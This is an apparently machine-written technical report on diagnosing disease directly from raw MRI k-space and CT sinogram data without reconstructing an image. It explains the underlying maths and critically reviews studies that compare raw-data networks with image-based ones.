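# Diagnosis straight from raw scanner data, and what a radiologist in the loop protects

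## How a scanner signal becomes an image and then a diagnosis

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) and computed tomography (CT) are the two main techniques for producing cross-sections of the living body. MRI uses magnetic fields and radio waves and gives good contrast between soft tissues such as brain, cartilage and muscle. CT uses X-rays and is much faster. In both, the scanner records signals, and a computer calculates an image from them. A radiologist, a doctor who specialises in interpreting scans, then reads the image and writes a report for the doctor who ordered it.

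A scanner's raw data are the measurements it records before any image exists, and reconstruction is the computation that turns them into an image. Several research groups have trained neural networks to produce a diagnostic answer directly from raw data, with no image for anyone to read. This is called image-free (or "imageless") diagnosis, and one argument for it is that reconstruction may lose information. To judge this approach, it helps to know what the raw data are, how they lead to a report, and how researchers score a diagnostic test.

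### MRI: k-space and the Fourier transform

During an MRI scan, a radio pulse excites protons in a slice of the body, and the protons then release the energy as radio waves. A receiver coil near the patient measures the total signal from the whole slice, so a single reading doesn't show where any part of the signal came from. *Reconstruction techniques for accelerating dynamic cardiovascular magnetic resonance imaging* (Phair, Botnar and Prieto, 2025) explains how scanners solve this problem. Before each reading, gradient coils vary the magnetic field across the slice, which imposes a known wave pattern on the signal. The reading then measures how strongly one spatial frequency is present in the slice. A low spatial frequency is a slow change from light to dark across the picture, and a high one is a fine ripple like those that make up edges and texture.

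The table of all these readings is k-space. Each entry, or sample, is a complex number. Its size (magnitude) gives the strength of the wave, and its angle (phase) gives the position of the crests. Each sample is a sum over the whole slice, so no sample corresponds to a place in it. Moratal, Vallés-Luch and colleagues (2008) demonstrate this on an image of a heart in *k-Space tutorial*. Keeping only the centre of k-space preserves the image's general contrast but loses its outlines, while keeping only the outer part leaves just the outlines. Stray electrical noise in the scanner room can spoil a single sample, which puts dark stripes across the entire image.

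The Fourier transform is the rule that takes an image to its spatial frequencies, and the inverse Fourier transform goes back. For one line of N pixels with values m(0) to m(N−1), the two rules are:

S(k) = Σ m(n) · e^(−2πikn/N), summing over all pixels n

m(n) = (1/N) · Σ S(k) · e^(+2πikn/N), summing over all samples k

The exponential is a number of size 1 whose angle depends on k and n. With four pixels it takes only the values 1, −i, −1 and i, so the sums are easy to do by hand. A healthy line of 10, 10, 10, 10 has the transform (40, 0, 0, 0). If a lesion adds 2 at position 2, counting from 0, the line becomes 10, 10, 12, 10. The first sample is then the sum of the pixels, 42. The second is 10 − 10i − 12 + 10i = −2, and the other two are calculated in the same way.

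| Lesion at | Pixels | k-space samples | Magnitudes | Phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 2 | 10, 10, 12, 10 | 42, −2, 2, −2 | 42, 2, 2, 2 | 0°, 180°, 0°, 180° |
| Position 1 | 10, 12, 10, 10 | 42, −2i, −2, 2i | 42, 2, 2, 2 | 0°, −90°, 180°, 90° |

The lesion changed one pixel, but all four samples differ from those of the healthy line. The magnitudes are the same in both rows, so someone who had only the magnitudes could work out that something adds 2 to the line, but not where. Only the phase encodes the position. The inverse transform recovers the position, and for position 2 in the first row it gives (42 + 2 + 2 + 2)/4 = 12.

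This follows from the Fourier shift theorem, under which moving an object changes the phase of its k-space samples but not their magnitudes. *Robust retrospective motion correction of head motion* uses the theorem to undo a patient's sideways movement by correcting the phase of each sample. Only the phase changes in the example because the background is uniform, so moving the lesion is the same as moving the whole line. In a real slice, moving a lesion against uneven surroundings would also change some magnitudes, though the phase would still carry most of the information about position.

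### CT: sinograms and filtered back-projection

A CT scanner sends X-rays through the body from many angles, and detectors on the far side measure how much gets through. Each tissue weakens the beam to a degree given by its attenuation coefficient. The logarithm of the ratio of the intensity sent to the intensity received equals the sum of the coefficients along the beam's path. The set of these sums for one angle is called a projection.

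The Radon transform converts a slice into its sums along every line. If f(x, y) is the attenuation at each point, then p(r, θ) is the sum of f along the line x cos θ + y sin θ = r, where θ is the projection angle and r is the line's distance from the centre. The sinogram is the table of these values by angle and detector position. It is named for its appearance, because a single dense point at (x, y) lands on the detector at r = x cos θ + y sin θ and traces a sine wave as the angle changes. *Machine Friendly Machine Learning* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2019) used sinograms of 360 angles by 729 detector positions, which hold almost exactly as many numbers as the 512 × 512 pixels of the corresponding images. A sinogram entry depends on the tissue along one line, whereas a k-space sample depends on the whole slice, but neither kind of data looks like anatomy to a human.

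Back-projection reconstructs the slice by spreading each measured sum evenly along the line it came from and adding up the results over all angles. Dense objects appear where many strong lines cross, but each has a wide halo. *Backprojection Wiener deconvolution for computed tomographic reconstruction* describes the result as a severely blurred image with too much density in the centre, where the projections intersect. Filtered back-projection removes the blur by filtering each projection before spreading it. The filter multiplies each spatial-frequency component of the projection by the size of its frequency, which strengthens fine detail and puts a shallow negative dip on either side of every peak. After spreading, the dips cancel the halos. *Improving reproducibility in synchrotron tomography using implementation-adapted filters* explains that the inversion is exact with complete, noiseless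 data. In practice it is an approximation, because detectors have a limited number of elements and scans use a limited number of angles.

The last step converts attenuation into CT numbers, on a scale that puts water at 0 and air at −1,000 Hounsfield units (HU).

*The evolution of image reconstruction for CT* (Willemink and Noël, 2018) reports that the first scanners of the early 1970s already used iterative methods, which start from a trial image, calculate the sinogram it would produce, compare that with the measured one, correct the image and repeat. Computers of the time were too slow for this, so filtered back-projection became the standard method, and iterative reconstruction returned to the clinic only in 2009. It returned because of the need to limit radiation dose. At a lower dose, fewer X-ray photons reach the detector and the measurements are noisier. *Low-Dose CT in the Age of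 Artificial Intelligence* (Qurashi, 2026) notes that the filter in filtered back-projection amplifies that noise in the image. Manufacturers now also sell neural network reconstruction, which introduces different errors.

### From reconstructed values to a report

Reconstruction produces a grid of numbers, which goes through several more steps before a diagnosis. In MRI, the first step is to combine the images from the receiver coils. In *fastMRI*, Zbontar, Knoll and colleagues (2018) released raw data from knee scans made at New York University with an array of 15 coils. Each coil records its own k-space and yields its own image, which is bright near the coil and dim further away. The computer usually merges these images by the root-sum-of-squares method. At every pixel, it squares the magnitude from each coil, adds the squares and takes the square root. Two coils with the values 3 and 4i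 would give √(9 + 16) = 5.

That answer no longer contains the letter i, and the phase of the image is lost with it. This phase is different from the phase of k-space, which encoded the lesion's position in the four-pixel example and which the inverse transform has already used to put each value in its place. The phase of the image is the angle at each pixel, and it reflects other things, including movement and small variations in the magnetic field. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Classification, Regression and Segmentation directly from k-Space in Cardiac MRI* that clinical diagnosis of the heart relies mostly on magnitude images, although the lost phase could help assess blood flow and tissue motion.

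CT software makes a comparable reduction when it displays the image. CT numbers span several thousand Hounsfield units (HU), far more than a person can tell apart as shades of grey, so the software shows only a chosen band, a step called windowing. Lee and colleagues used a brain window centred at 50 HU with a width of 100, which shows everything below 0 as black and everything above 100 as white. Without the window, fresh blood and brain tissue would look almost alike because they differ by only a few tens of units. The full range stays in the file, and the radiologist can change the window at any time.

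Hospitals store the finished images as DICOM (Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine) files in an archive that radiologists read from. They seldom keep the raw data. The fastMRI release includes thousands of examinations for which only DICOM images remain, and Zbontar and colleagues warn that a Fourier transform of such an image does not recover the original measurements, because the manufacturer's software has processed the image further. Anyone who wants to train a network on raw data therefore has to collect it specially or compute a substitute from finished images.

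A radiologist then reads the images. In *fastMRI+, Clinical pathology annotations for knee and brain*, Zhao, Yaman and colleagues (2022) give an unusually complete record of the steps from raw data to reading for 1,172 of the fastMRI knees. They applied the inverse transform to the data from each coil, combined the coils and converted the result to DICOM. A radiologist who specialises in bones and joints then went through the slices, adjusted brightness, contrast and magnification, and drew a box around each abnormality. The task was narrower than clinical work because the radiologist had only one series of images per knee, all in the same plane. A normal knee examination at the same hospital had five series in three planes, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that an accurate diagnosis typically needs several series. In clinical work, the radiologist also compares the scan with earlier ones,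 considers the referring doctor's question and answers it in words.

### Recording less: undersampling

An MRI examination can easily take more than 30 minutes, which limits the number of patients a hospital can scan and gives each patient more time to move. The scanner fills k-space line by line, sending a pulse, taking a reading and waiting before the next pulse. *Pushing CT and MR Imaging to the Molecular Level* gives the typical scan time as the repetition time (the interval between pulses) multiplied by the number of lines and the number of slices. One slice of 320 lines with a repetition time of 2.5 seconds therefore takes 800 seconds. Recording only every fourth line reduces this to 200 seconds. The knee protocol at New York University collected four lines after each pulse, which also divides the scan time by four but doesn't skip any lines.

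Undersampling means recording only part of k-space, and an acceleration factor of R means the scanner recorded 1/R of it. The scanner has to skip whole lines to save time, because skipping samples within a line would save almost none.

Suppose the lesion in the four-pixel line is at position 2 and the scanner records only the first and third samples, 42 and 2. With zeros in place of the missing samples, the inverse transform gives 11, 10, 11, 10. The lesion appears twice, at half strength and half a line apart. This overlap of displaced copies is called aliasing. A lesion at position 0 would have produced the same 42 and 2, so no calculation on these two numbers alone can determine which position is correct. We can still tell from them that the line is not uniform.

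To make a usable image, the computer needs information from elsewhere, some of which comes from symmetry. In the second row of the table, the samples −2i and 2i mirror each other, as they must for any image without phase, so one of them is redundant. In practice, images have some phase, so methods that rely on the symmetry record slightly more than half of k-space.

The coils also help recover the image when samples are missing. If a coil picked up only positions 2 and 3, its two samples would be 22 and 2, and the inverse transform would turn them into 6, 5, 6, 5. Since the coil can't detect positions 0 and 1, the values there must be false copies. Doubling the other two values, because half the samples were missing, restores the correct 12 and 10. Real coils overlap and add noise, and Zbontar and colleagues say this method usually speeds up clinical scans by a factor of two to three.

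Going further requires assumptions about what images normally look like, either written as a mathematical rule or learned by a neural network from examples. The fastMRI benchmark tests such methods at R = 4 and R = 8. It always keeps a small block of lines at the centre of k-space (8% of all lines at R = 4 and 4% at R = 8) and drops most of the rest.

CT can also leave out measurements, by taking projections at fewer angles. The aim is to lower the radiation dose, since a CT scan is already quick. Willemink and Noël expected this approach to cut the dose further, by a factor of two or more, if manufacturers built X-ray tubes suited to it.

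### Measures of accuracy

Most image-free systems answer a closed question, one with a fixed set of answers, such as "Is there a haemorrhage?" Two measures of their performance are sensitivity, the share of diseased cases they flag, and specificity, the share of healthy cases they clear. A neural network usually gives a score rather than a yes or no, so someone has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as an alarm. A lower threshold catches more disease but raises more false alarms.

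The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) describes the scores without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random diseased case scores above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If three diseased cases score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two healthy ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the diseased case scores higher in five of the six diseased-healthy pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. At a threshold of 0.5, the same scores give a sensitivity of 2/3 and a specificity of 1/2.

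A doctor can't judge from these figures alone how far to trust a positive result. That also depends on prevalence, the share of cases that have the disease, which is often far higher in research collections than in a clinic. Of the 720 head CT scans that Lee and colleagues gathered, 519 showed a haemorrhage. Zhao and colleagues' reader found a torn meniscus, the cartilage pad inside the knee, in 663 of 1,172 knees. *The MRI Scanner as a Diagnostic* (Du, Dharmakumar and Tsaftaris, 2024) drew on the same knees but counted single slices, and only 11.1% of its test slices showed a tear. The table applies a hypothetical test, with a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, to 1,000 cases at each of these prevalences and to a group in which one person in a hundred is ill.

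| Cases | Diseased per 1,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head scans of Lee and colleagues | 721 | 649 | 28 | 96% |
| Knees of Zhao and colleagues | 566 | 509 | 43 | 92% |
| Knee slices of Du and colleagues | 111 | 100 | 89 | 53% |
| One person in 100 ill | 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% |

The test is the same in every row, but in the last row eleven of every twelve alarms are false. All-clears, by contrast, are more reliable in the last row, where 891 of 892 would be correct, than in the first, where more than a fifth would be wrong.

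### The image and the reader

Proposals for diagnosis from raw data often treat two changes as one: removing the image and removing the radiologist. Li and colleagues, for example, use a single sentence to encourage researchers to explore k-space and to pursue automated diagnosis with less human intervention. Either change can be made without the other, so there are four possible combinations.

| | A radiologist reads | No radiologist reads |
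|---|---|---|
| **An image exists** | Ordinary practice, with or without software that marks suspicious areas | Autonomous reading: a machine issues the final report from the image |
| **No image exists** | A network gives an answer from raw data, and a radiologist decides what should follow | The scanner works like a laboratory test and returns a result |

In this report, a diagnosis is image-free if it involves no image for a person to read. Du and colleagues' system applies an inverse Fourier transform to partial k-space data and classifies the resulting rough picture, but its diagnosis still counts as image-free because nobody looks at that picture.

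Lee and colleagues suggested a use for their network that belongs in the lower left cell. The network would check sinograms for haemorrhage in the field, so that patients without one could move sooner towards possible stroke treatment. A full-dose CT could then confirm the result. Until that second scan, the radiologist would have the network's answer and the patient's history, but no image to check for haemorrhage.

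## The case for leaving out the image

*On the Feasibility of Deep Learning Classification from Raw Signal Data* (Enyedi, 2024) proposes training neural networks on the signals that scanners record, each labelled with the disorder that specialists found in the patient. Enyedi expects these networks to be more accurate than networks trained on images, because reconstruction discards or rounds off part of what the scanner measured. The network would produce a preliminary diagnosis, and the doctor would still have "the final word".

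He ran no experiment, and he concludes that such training isn't feasible yet. He ranks five barriers, with the most important first.

| Barrier | Enyedi's remedy |
|---|---|
| Raw data are scarce | Give hospitals and manufacturers reasons to share them, and build more scanners |
| Computing power is lacking | Spread the training over many machines, and eventually use quantum computers |
| Data formats differ | Get manufacturers and large customers to agree on a few standards |
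| Privacy limits sharing | Rely on raw files being more anonymous than images |
| Specialists show little interest | Help researchers to find funding |

The computing barrier may be lower than he suggests. He assumes 5 to 25 gigabytes per training example, but those figures come from a research collection of sub-millimetre brain scans at 7 tesla, a stronger field than most hospital scanners have. He also cites a rule that training needs ten labelled examples for every input feature. By that rule, Lee and colleagues would have needed 2.6 million labelled slices, because each of their full sinograms has 262,440 numbers, yet their network learned to detect haemorrhage from 4,117. The privacy remedy is also weak, because anyone who has the complete raw data of a head scan can reconstruct the head, including the face, even though the raw file may look anonymous.

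Enyedi reports that the literature he analysed contained no deep learning directly on radiology scanner data, but he overlooked several studies. Lee and colleagues had trained networks on sinograms five years earlier, although they computed those sinograms from finished images. *From Signal to Knowledge* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2024) used recorded CT data from 276 patients and lists several earlier simulations. It traces the idea to Wang's *A Perspective on Deep Imaging* (2016), which sketched direct paths from scanner data to medical action. Wang thought it highly likely that such paths would need an internal layer "essentially equivalent" to an image.

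Philips was also early, first applying for a patent on diagnosis from k-space and sinograms in May 2017. The European Patent Office granted its version in September 2024. In *Machine Learning on Raw Medical Imaging Data for Clinical Decision Support*, the inventors, Swisher and Pien (2024), object to reconstruction because it takes time, introduces artefacts and produces a wider range of values than a screen can display. The delay was already shrinking when they wrote, since by their own figures graphics processors could complete an advanced MRI reconstruction in 97 seconds, compared with 23 minutes on an ordinary processor.

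In a small test described in the patent, Swisher and Pien computed sinograms from 224 brain CT images, 136 of which showed a haemorrhage. They multiplied each sinogram by a matrix of random numbers, which mixed its entries into 28,000 sums, about 3.5% of the original count. A support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that separates two groups by the widest margin, then classified the results with a sensitivity of 92.4% and a specificity of 97.2%. The inventors claim that raw data give at least as much accuracy as images, but they report no image classifier for comparison. Two of their three designs also reconstruct the image and deliver it with the machine's score.

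These proposals rest on three arguments: that the image has lost information, that a diagnosis needs fewer measurements than an image does, and that scanners could be cheaper if nobody had to look at the result. Each needs different evidence.

### Information lost on the way to the image

Let Y be the disease, S the signal and X the image. The mutual information I(Y;S) measures, in bits, how much knowing S reduces our uncertainty about Y. If the computer makes X from S alone, the data processing inequality applies:

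I(Y;X) ≤ I(Y;S)

An image cannot contain more information about the disease than the raw signal it was computed from. This holds even for a reconstruction network trained on thousands of other patients, because the network adds knowledge of what scans usually look like but adds no new measurements of this patient.

The two sides are equal when X can be converted back into S, because the inequality then applies in both directions. They are also equal when the discarded part was unrelated to the disease. In the four-pixel line of the previous section, the magnitudes of the k-space samples were enough to detect a lesion, but the phases were needed to locate it. Discarding the phases therefore loses no information about Y if Y is whether the line contains a lesion, but loses the whole bit if Y is which of two equally likely positions the lesion occupies.

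| Step | Reversible? | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse Fourier transform of complete, complex k-space | Yes | None |
| Filtered back-projection of a complete sinogram | Nearly | Some detail, through interpolation and the weighting of noisy beams |
| Root-sum-of-squares coil combination | No | Phase, and the differences between coils |
| Rounding to whole numbers for storage | No | Differences smaller than one step |
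| Windowing | Not on the screen, but the file keeps the full range | Contrast outside the chosen band |

Researchers disagree about the CT row. Wang held that reconstruction from complete data keeps basically all the information, even when the data are noisy. He et al. believe that reconstruction errors cause a loss of diagnostic knowledge that is hard to recover. The inequality can't settle this because it gives only the direction of the loss, not its size.

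For MRI, one group of advocates rejects the argument that images lose information. *An imageless magnetic resonance framework for fast and cost-effective decision-making* (González-Cebrián, García-Cristóbal and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Fourier transform is lossless, so k-space and the image have the same diagnostic value. That is correct if the phase is kept and each coil has its own image. Information is lost afterwards, when the software merges the coils and drops the phase. A hospital could avoid this by saving the complex image from each coil, which a network could then read. The loss therefore gives hospitals a reason to store better images, but only a weak reason to leave them out.

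He and colleagues note that their raw data take up 10 to 20 times as much space as the images, for example 2 gigabytes against 180 megabytes, but this doesn't show that the raw data contain more information about the disease. Much of a raw file is repetition, such as 15 coils recording the same slice. A yes-or-no question involves at most one bit of uncertainty, so what matters is whether reconstruction preserves the information needed to answer it.

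When researchers compute raw data from finished images, as Lee and colleagues did, the sinogram is the processed version, so by the same inequality it can't contain more information about the disease than the image does. If a network is more accurate on such a sinogram than on the image, the improvement must come from something other than extra information.

### Information that a network can use

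Mutual information takes no account of how hard the information is to extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an intercepted, encrypted message. A reader with unlimited computing power could learn as much from the encrypted text as from the plain text, but any real reader learns far more from the plain text.

Their measure of usable information takes this into account by fixing a set V of prediction methods, such as all networks of a certain design. It compares the lowest average prediction error that a method in V can achieve without the input and with it:

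I_V(S→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|S)

Here H_V is that lowest error, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. If V contains every possible method, the result is ordinary mutual information. If V is limited, processing the data can increase the result, as decoding the message does. *Data Checklist* (2024), which uses this measure to test datasets, describes the gain as existing information becoming easier to use. The data processing inequality still holds, because it applies to ordinary mutual information.

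Reconstruction may be a decoding step of this kind. Most networks for medical images are convolutional, which means they slide small filters across a grid to detect patterns among neighbouring values. This works on images because neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same tissue and a lesion looks much the same wherever it is. In k-space, neighbouring samples represent different waves across the whole slice, and moving a lesion changes their phases. In a sinogram, a lesion appears as a curve too long for a small filter to cover.

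The results of Lee and colleagues fit this explanation. On the same full-range sinograms, a standard network with square filters had an AUC of 0.873, while one with elongated filters reached 0.918. Both networks had the same information, so the difference must lie in how they used it. Windowing provides stronger evidence, because it destroys information yet raised the AUC of the group's image network from 0.898 to 0.972.

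Swisher and Pien argue that a small lesion is hard for a computer to find in an image because most of the image is irrelevant, whereas in k-space the lesion's signal is spread widely, so a network doesn't need to search for it. But the signal from healthy tissue is spread just as widely. The Fourier transform that relates k-space to the image preserves a signal's total energy, apart from a fixed scaling factor, so the lesion is no stronger relative to the rest of the head in k-space than in the image.

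Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, worked out how the value of processing depends on the amount of training data. They first prove that processing can't help a perfect classifier, one that knows the exact probabilities. They then study a classifier that has to learn. Each case is a list of d numbers, scattered by random noise around the average for its class. The classifier estimates the two averages from N training cases per class and assigns each new case to the nearer one. If √q is half the distance between the true averages divided by the standard deviation of the noise, the error rate is approximately

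Q( √q / √(1 + (d/(2q) + 1)/N + d/(4qN²)) )

where Q(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The number of values d appears only in terms divided by N. Irrelevant values therefore do harm while the training set is small, and the harm fades as it grows. Turgeman and Tirer apply a projection that shortens the list but keeps the two averages equally far apart, and they show that with balanced classes it lowers this error rate for every finite N. The table gives the formula's results for √q = 1.5 when processing cuts 2,000 values to 1,000.

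| Training cases per class | Error without processing | Error with processing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 26.1% | 20.2% |
| 10,000 | 7.1% | 6.9% |
| Unlimited | 6.7% | 6.7% |

The projection can be learned from unlabelled cases, which matters in medicine because labels are expensive. Reconstruction needs no labels either, since it relies on the known physics of the scanner. But the comparison is limited, because the inverse Fourier transform doesn't reduce the number of values, so any benefit must come from how it arranges them. Coil combination is closer to the projection, because it turns 15 complex numbers per pixel into a single real one. Turgeman and Tirer also tested their theory on noisy photographs, where removing noise before classification reduced errors, but they used no medical scans.

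To test the lost-information argument fairly, researchers would train networks on three versions of the same scans: the recorded raw data, complex images that keep every coil, and ordinary magnitude images. If the lost information matters, networks trained on either of the first two should outperform those trained on magnitude images, even as the training set grows. If only the networks trained on raw data did better, the cause would have to be the networks, since the complex images contain the same information as the raw data.

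He et al. came closest to such a test with their work on CT. They added a raw-data network to existing image models and report that the AUC rose by 0.01 to 0.12, which they take as proof that raw data contain diagnostic information missing from the images. But combining two networks often improves accuracy even when both read the same input. Adding a second image network instead would show how much of the gain came from the combination alone.

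### A label is a smaller target than an image

Zhang, Kafali and colleagues (2026), in *No Image, No Problem*, make a different case, based on undersampled heart scans. At an acceleration factor of 4, the scanner records 4,096 samples for a 128 × 128-pixel picture with 16,384 unknown values. Countless pictures fit the same samples, so finding the right one is an ill-posed problem. Diagnosing coronary artery disease requires only a yes or no, which Zhang and colleagues call "mathematically much more well-posed". They find it paradoxical to solve the harder problem of reconstructing the picture first.

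The argument holds only if every plausible picture that fits the recorded samples would lead to the same diagnosis. In that case the samples are sufficient, however uncertain the picture is. If some of the pictures show disease and others don't, no network can be sure of the answer.

The four-pixel line illustrates both outcomes. The first and third samples are enough to detect the lesion, though they leave its position ambiguous. But if a disease instead brightens one pixel and darkens another, so that the line becomes 11, 10, 9, 10, the first sample is 40 and the third is 11 − 10 + 9 − 10 = 0, exactly as in a healthy line. Only the missing samples could reveal this disease, even though the task is still just to tell whether it is present. How far a scan can be shortened therefore depends on the disease and on which samples the scanner records.

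Even where the condition holds, it justifies recording less data but doesn't justify leaving out the image. An inverse Fourier transform with zeros in the gaps keeps every recorded sample, so the resulting picture contains as much information as the undersampled data. The system of Du and colleagues takes advantage of this by classifying these rough pictures. When the target is small, the picture just doesn't have to be faithful enough for a radiologist.

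The network of Zhang and colleagues may contain something close to an image. They attached a decoder to its internal representation and obtained pictures almost as accurate as those of a specialised reconstruction method, with a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 38.18 decibels against 38.30. Wang had predicted this. The result was partly by design, though, because Zhang's team had trained the network to match its representation of undersampled k-space to that of the complete image.

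To confirm the argument, researchers would have to give the same undersampled data to a direct network and to the best available combination of reconstruction and image classifier, then gradually raise the acceleration. The direct network should stay accurate after the combination starts to fail. Zhang and colleagues tested their own network on simulated scans at different accelerations. It worked at factors of up to 8, but some of its predictions failed at 16. Recorded scans would be a harder test because they contain noise and movement that a simulation may leave out.

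### Scanners built for human eyes

González-Cebrián and colleagues say access to MRI is limited around the world because scanners are tailored to human vision. An MRI scanner needs a strong, extremely uniform magnet to give a clear, undistorted picture, and precise gradient coils to encode position. Encoding position takes up most of the scan. Lee and colleagues similarly argue that in CT, a neural network that tolerates sparse sinograms could work with fewer and simpler detectors.

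González-Cebrián and colleagues give as one example hydrocephalus, an abnormal build-up of the fluid that surrounds the brain and fills its cavities. They suggest a handheld device with a one-sided magnet, a single radio coil and no gradient coils, and estimate that its parts would cost less than €3,000.

Such a device could work because fluid and brain tissue lose their signal at very different rates. At 1.5 tesla, the decay times (T₂) they quote are 1,900 milliseconds for fluid, 77 for grey matter and 67 for white matter. The share of signal left after a time t is e^(−t/T₂), so after 300 milliseconds the fluid still has 85% of its signal and brain tissue has about 2% or less. Almost all the signal the coil receives at that point comes from fluid, so its strength indicates how much fluid there is, even if nobody knows where the signal came from. In the weak, uneven field of a cheap magnet,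 the decay times would be different and the signal would fade faster, so these numbers illustrate the principle and don't predict how well a device would perform.

Feeding an ordinary scanner's raw data to a network brings none of these savings, because the hospital has already paid for the magnet and the patient has already had the full scan. The savings require a machine that can't make a normal image. In Enyedi's scheme, a doctor who doubts the network can have the image reconstructed from the same data, but with the handheld device, the doctor would have to send the patient for another scan.

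Supporting this argument would require tests of a working device on patients, including some whose condition is easy to mistake for the target disease. For example, the brain often shrinks with age, leaving more room for fluid, so a measurement of total fluid might not distinguish this shrinkage from hydrocephalus. The cost comparison would also have to include the scans that follow a positive result. If the device were as accurate as the hypothetical test in the previous section and one person in 100 were ill, testing 1,000 people would produce 108 alarms, nearly all of them false. The device would save money if all 1,000 people would otherwise have had an ordinary MRI scan. If most would have had no scan, it would add 108 examinations to the queue for the expensive scanner.

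## Networks that read raw CT and MRI data

Researchers have trained most image-free networks on simulated raw data, which they computed from the images of ordinary scans. To test whether reading raw data helps, they have to compare such a network with one that reads images of the same patients. But network designs that work well on images often work poorly on sinograms and k-space, so a difference in accuracy may come from the data or from the design.

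### SinoNet and brain haemorrhage

Lee and colleagues adapted SinoNet, their network for sinograms, from Inception-v3, which recognises objects in photographs. An Inception network runs filters of several sizes side by side and stacks their outputs, so it can detect small and large patterns at the same stage. SinoNet's filters are rectangular, some longer across the projection angles and others longer along the detector.

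The filter's shape matters because tissue appears in a sinogram as a sine wave. Neighbouring columns of the full sinograms are half a degree apart, so a square filter of three columns by three rows covers only 1.5° of a 180° sweep, and the sine wave of a haemorrhage is almost straight over that range. A filter that spans more angles covers more of the wave and can detect its slope, which depends on where the tissue lies. A filter that extends along the detector compares neighbouring beams at one angle, which helps it detect the edge of a dense region.

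Lee and colleagues first trained their networks to recognise which of 16 body regions a slice came from, using 56,334 slices from 200 whole-body scans. They then retrained them to detect haemorrhage in single slices of head scans, which five neuroradiologists had labelled by consensus. To simulate sparse scans, they kept one angle in nine and averaged the detector readings in groups of nine, which cut each sinogram from 262,440 numbers to 3,200. The image network, a standard Inception-v3, received images that a separate neural network had reconstructed from the same sparse sinograms. The table shows the AUC for haemorrhage on 950 test slices.

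| Angles × detector positions | Image network, full range | SinoNet, full range | Image network, windowed | SinoNet, windowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360 × 729 | 0.898 | 0.918 | 0.972 | 0.951 |
| 120 × 240 | 0.893 | 0.915 | 0.953 | 0.947 |
| 40 × 80 | 0.885 | 0.899 | 0.909 | 0.942 |

With complete, windowed data, the image network's AUC was 0.021 higher than SinoNet's. With the sparsest data it was 0.033 lower, because the image network's AUC dropped steeply while SinoNet's hardly changed. On the easier task of identifying the body region, the image network matched or slightly outperformed SinoNet throughout, scoring 97.9% against 97.4% on complete windowed data and 97.2% against 97.1% on the sparsest.

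These figures compare two networks as well as two kinds of data. Inception-v3, the standard network from the previous section, had an AUC of 0.873 on complete full-range sinograms and 0.852 on the sparsest ones, compared with 0.898 and 0.885 on the matching images. So with the same network, images gave a higher AUC at every density, and SinoNet's lead in the full-range columns comes from the redesign. The group didn't try a comparable redesign of the image network. For windowed data, where SinoNet's advantage is largest, it reports no results for Inception-v3 on sinograms.

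Another problem with the windowed columns is that Lee and colleagues applied the brain window to the finished image and then computed the sinogram, which a scanner can't do. Suppose a beam crosses three pixels with values of 1,000 for skull, 70 for blood and 35 for brain. Windowing the image first limits the skull to 100, so the sum is 205 and the blood makes up a third of it. The scanner records only the total, 1,105, and there is no way to tell from that how much to cut off. Lee and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and suggest detectors that sort X-rays by energy. Until someone builds such a system, the full-range columns are the better guide, and they show an advantage of 0.014 with the sparsest data.

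Lee and colleagues also get one of their radiation dose savings wrong. They take the dose to be proportional to the number of angles, and report that a threefold cut in angles saves 33% and a ninefold cut saves 89%. The 89% is right, but a scan with a third of the angles delivers a third of the dose, so a threefold cut saves about 67%. Their other dose figures are consistent with this. An average head scan at their hospital delivers 50 milligray, and they estimate 6 to 16 milligray for sparse scans, which is roughly a ninth to a third of 50.

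A better image pipeline might reduce SinoNet's advantage on sparse data. In *Improving Automated Hemorrhage Detection at Sparse-View CT via U-Net-based Artifact Reduction* (2024), a U-Net, a network that takes in an image and returns another of the same size, removed the artefacts caused by missing angles. An automated detector kept an AUC of 0.97 on the cleaned images as the number of angles fell from 4,096 to 256. But 256 angles are still more than six times SinoNet's 40, and the two studies used different patients, so they don't show which method would do better at 40 angles.

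Later sinogram studies report larger gains. In *Fully automated sinogram-based deep learning model* (2023), Sindhura, Al Fahim and colleagues describe a two-stage system that detects haemorrhages and classifies them by type. According to *Enhancing Digital Breast Tomosynthesis Sinograms via Budget-Constrained PSO–Nelder–Mead*, the system improved accuracy per patient by 27% over methods that read CT images in the most favourable comparison. The same paper describes a network by Yoon and colleagues for limited-angle CT, in which the scanner views the body from only part of a half-turn. With data from only 30°, the network outlined haemorrhages with a Dice score of 0.57, against 0.53 for the best method that reconstructed an image first.

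The Dice score measures how well two outlines agree. It is twice the area they share divided by the sum of their areas, so 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no overlap. If a network and a doctor each mark 100 pixels and 57 of those pixels overlap, the score is 0.57. Both results here are poor, though the sinogram network's is somewhat better.

### Lung nodules from CT raw data

A nodule in the lung can be cancer, a scar or an old infection, and some apparent nodules are blood vessels seen end-on. In *Improved computer-aided detection of pulmonary nodules via deep learning*, Gao, Tan and colleagues (2019) trained a network to tell real nodules from false candidates in 208 patients. Conventional software first searched the CT images for anything suspicious. The researchers then cut out each candidate, removed its surroundings, scaled it to 40 × 40 pixels and computed its sinogram.

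The network had an AUC of 0.91 on sinograms and 0.89 on images, and a version that took both reached 0.92. Unlike Lee and colleagues, the group used the same small network for both kinds of input, so network design doesn't explain the difference in AUC. Neither does extra information, because the sinograms came from the images. Increasing the number of angles from 40 to 640 gave the network 16 times as much data but raised the AUC only from 0.905 to 0.912.

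All these figures are less certain because Gao and colleagues split the data by candidate rather than by patient, so candidates from one person's lungs could appear in both training and testing. That would have helped both networks, perhaps unequally. The software had also already used the image to find the candidates, so only the last step worked without it.

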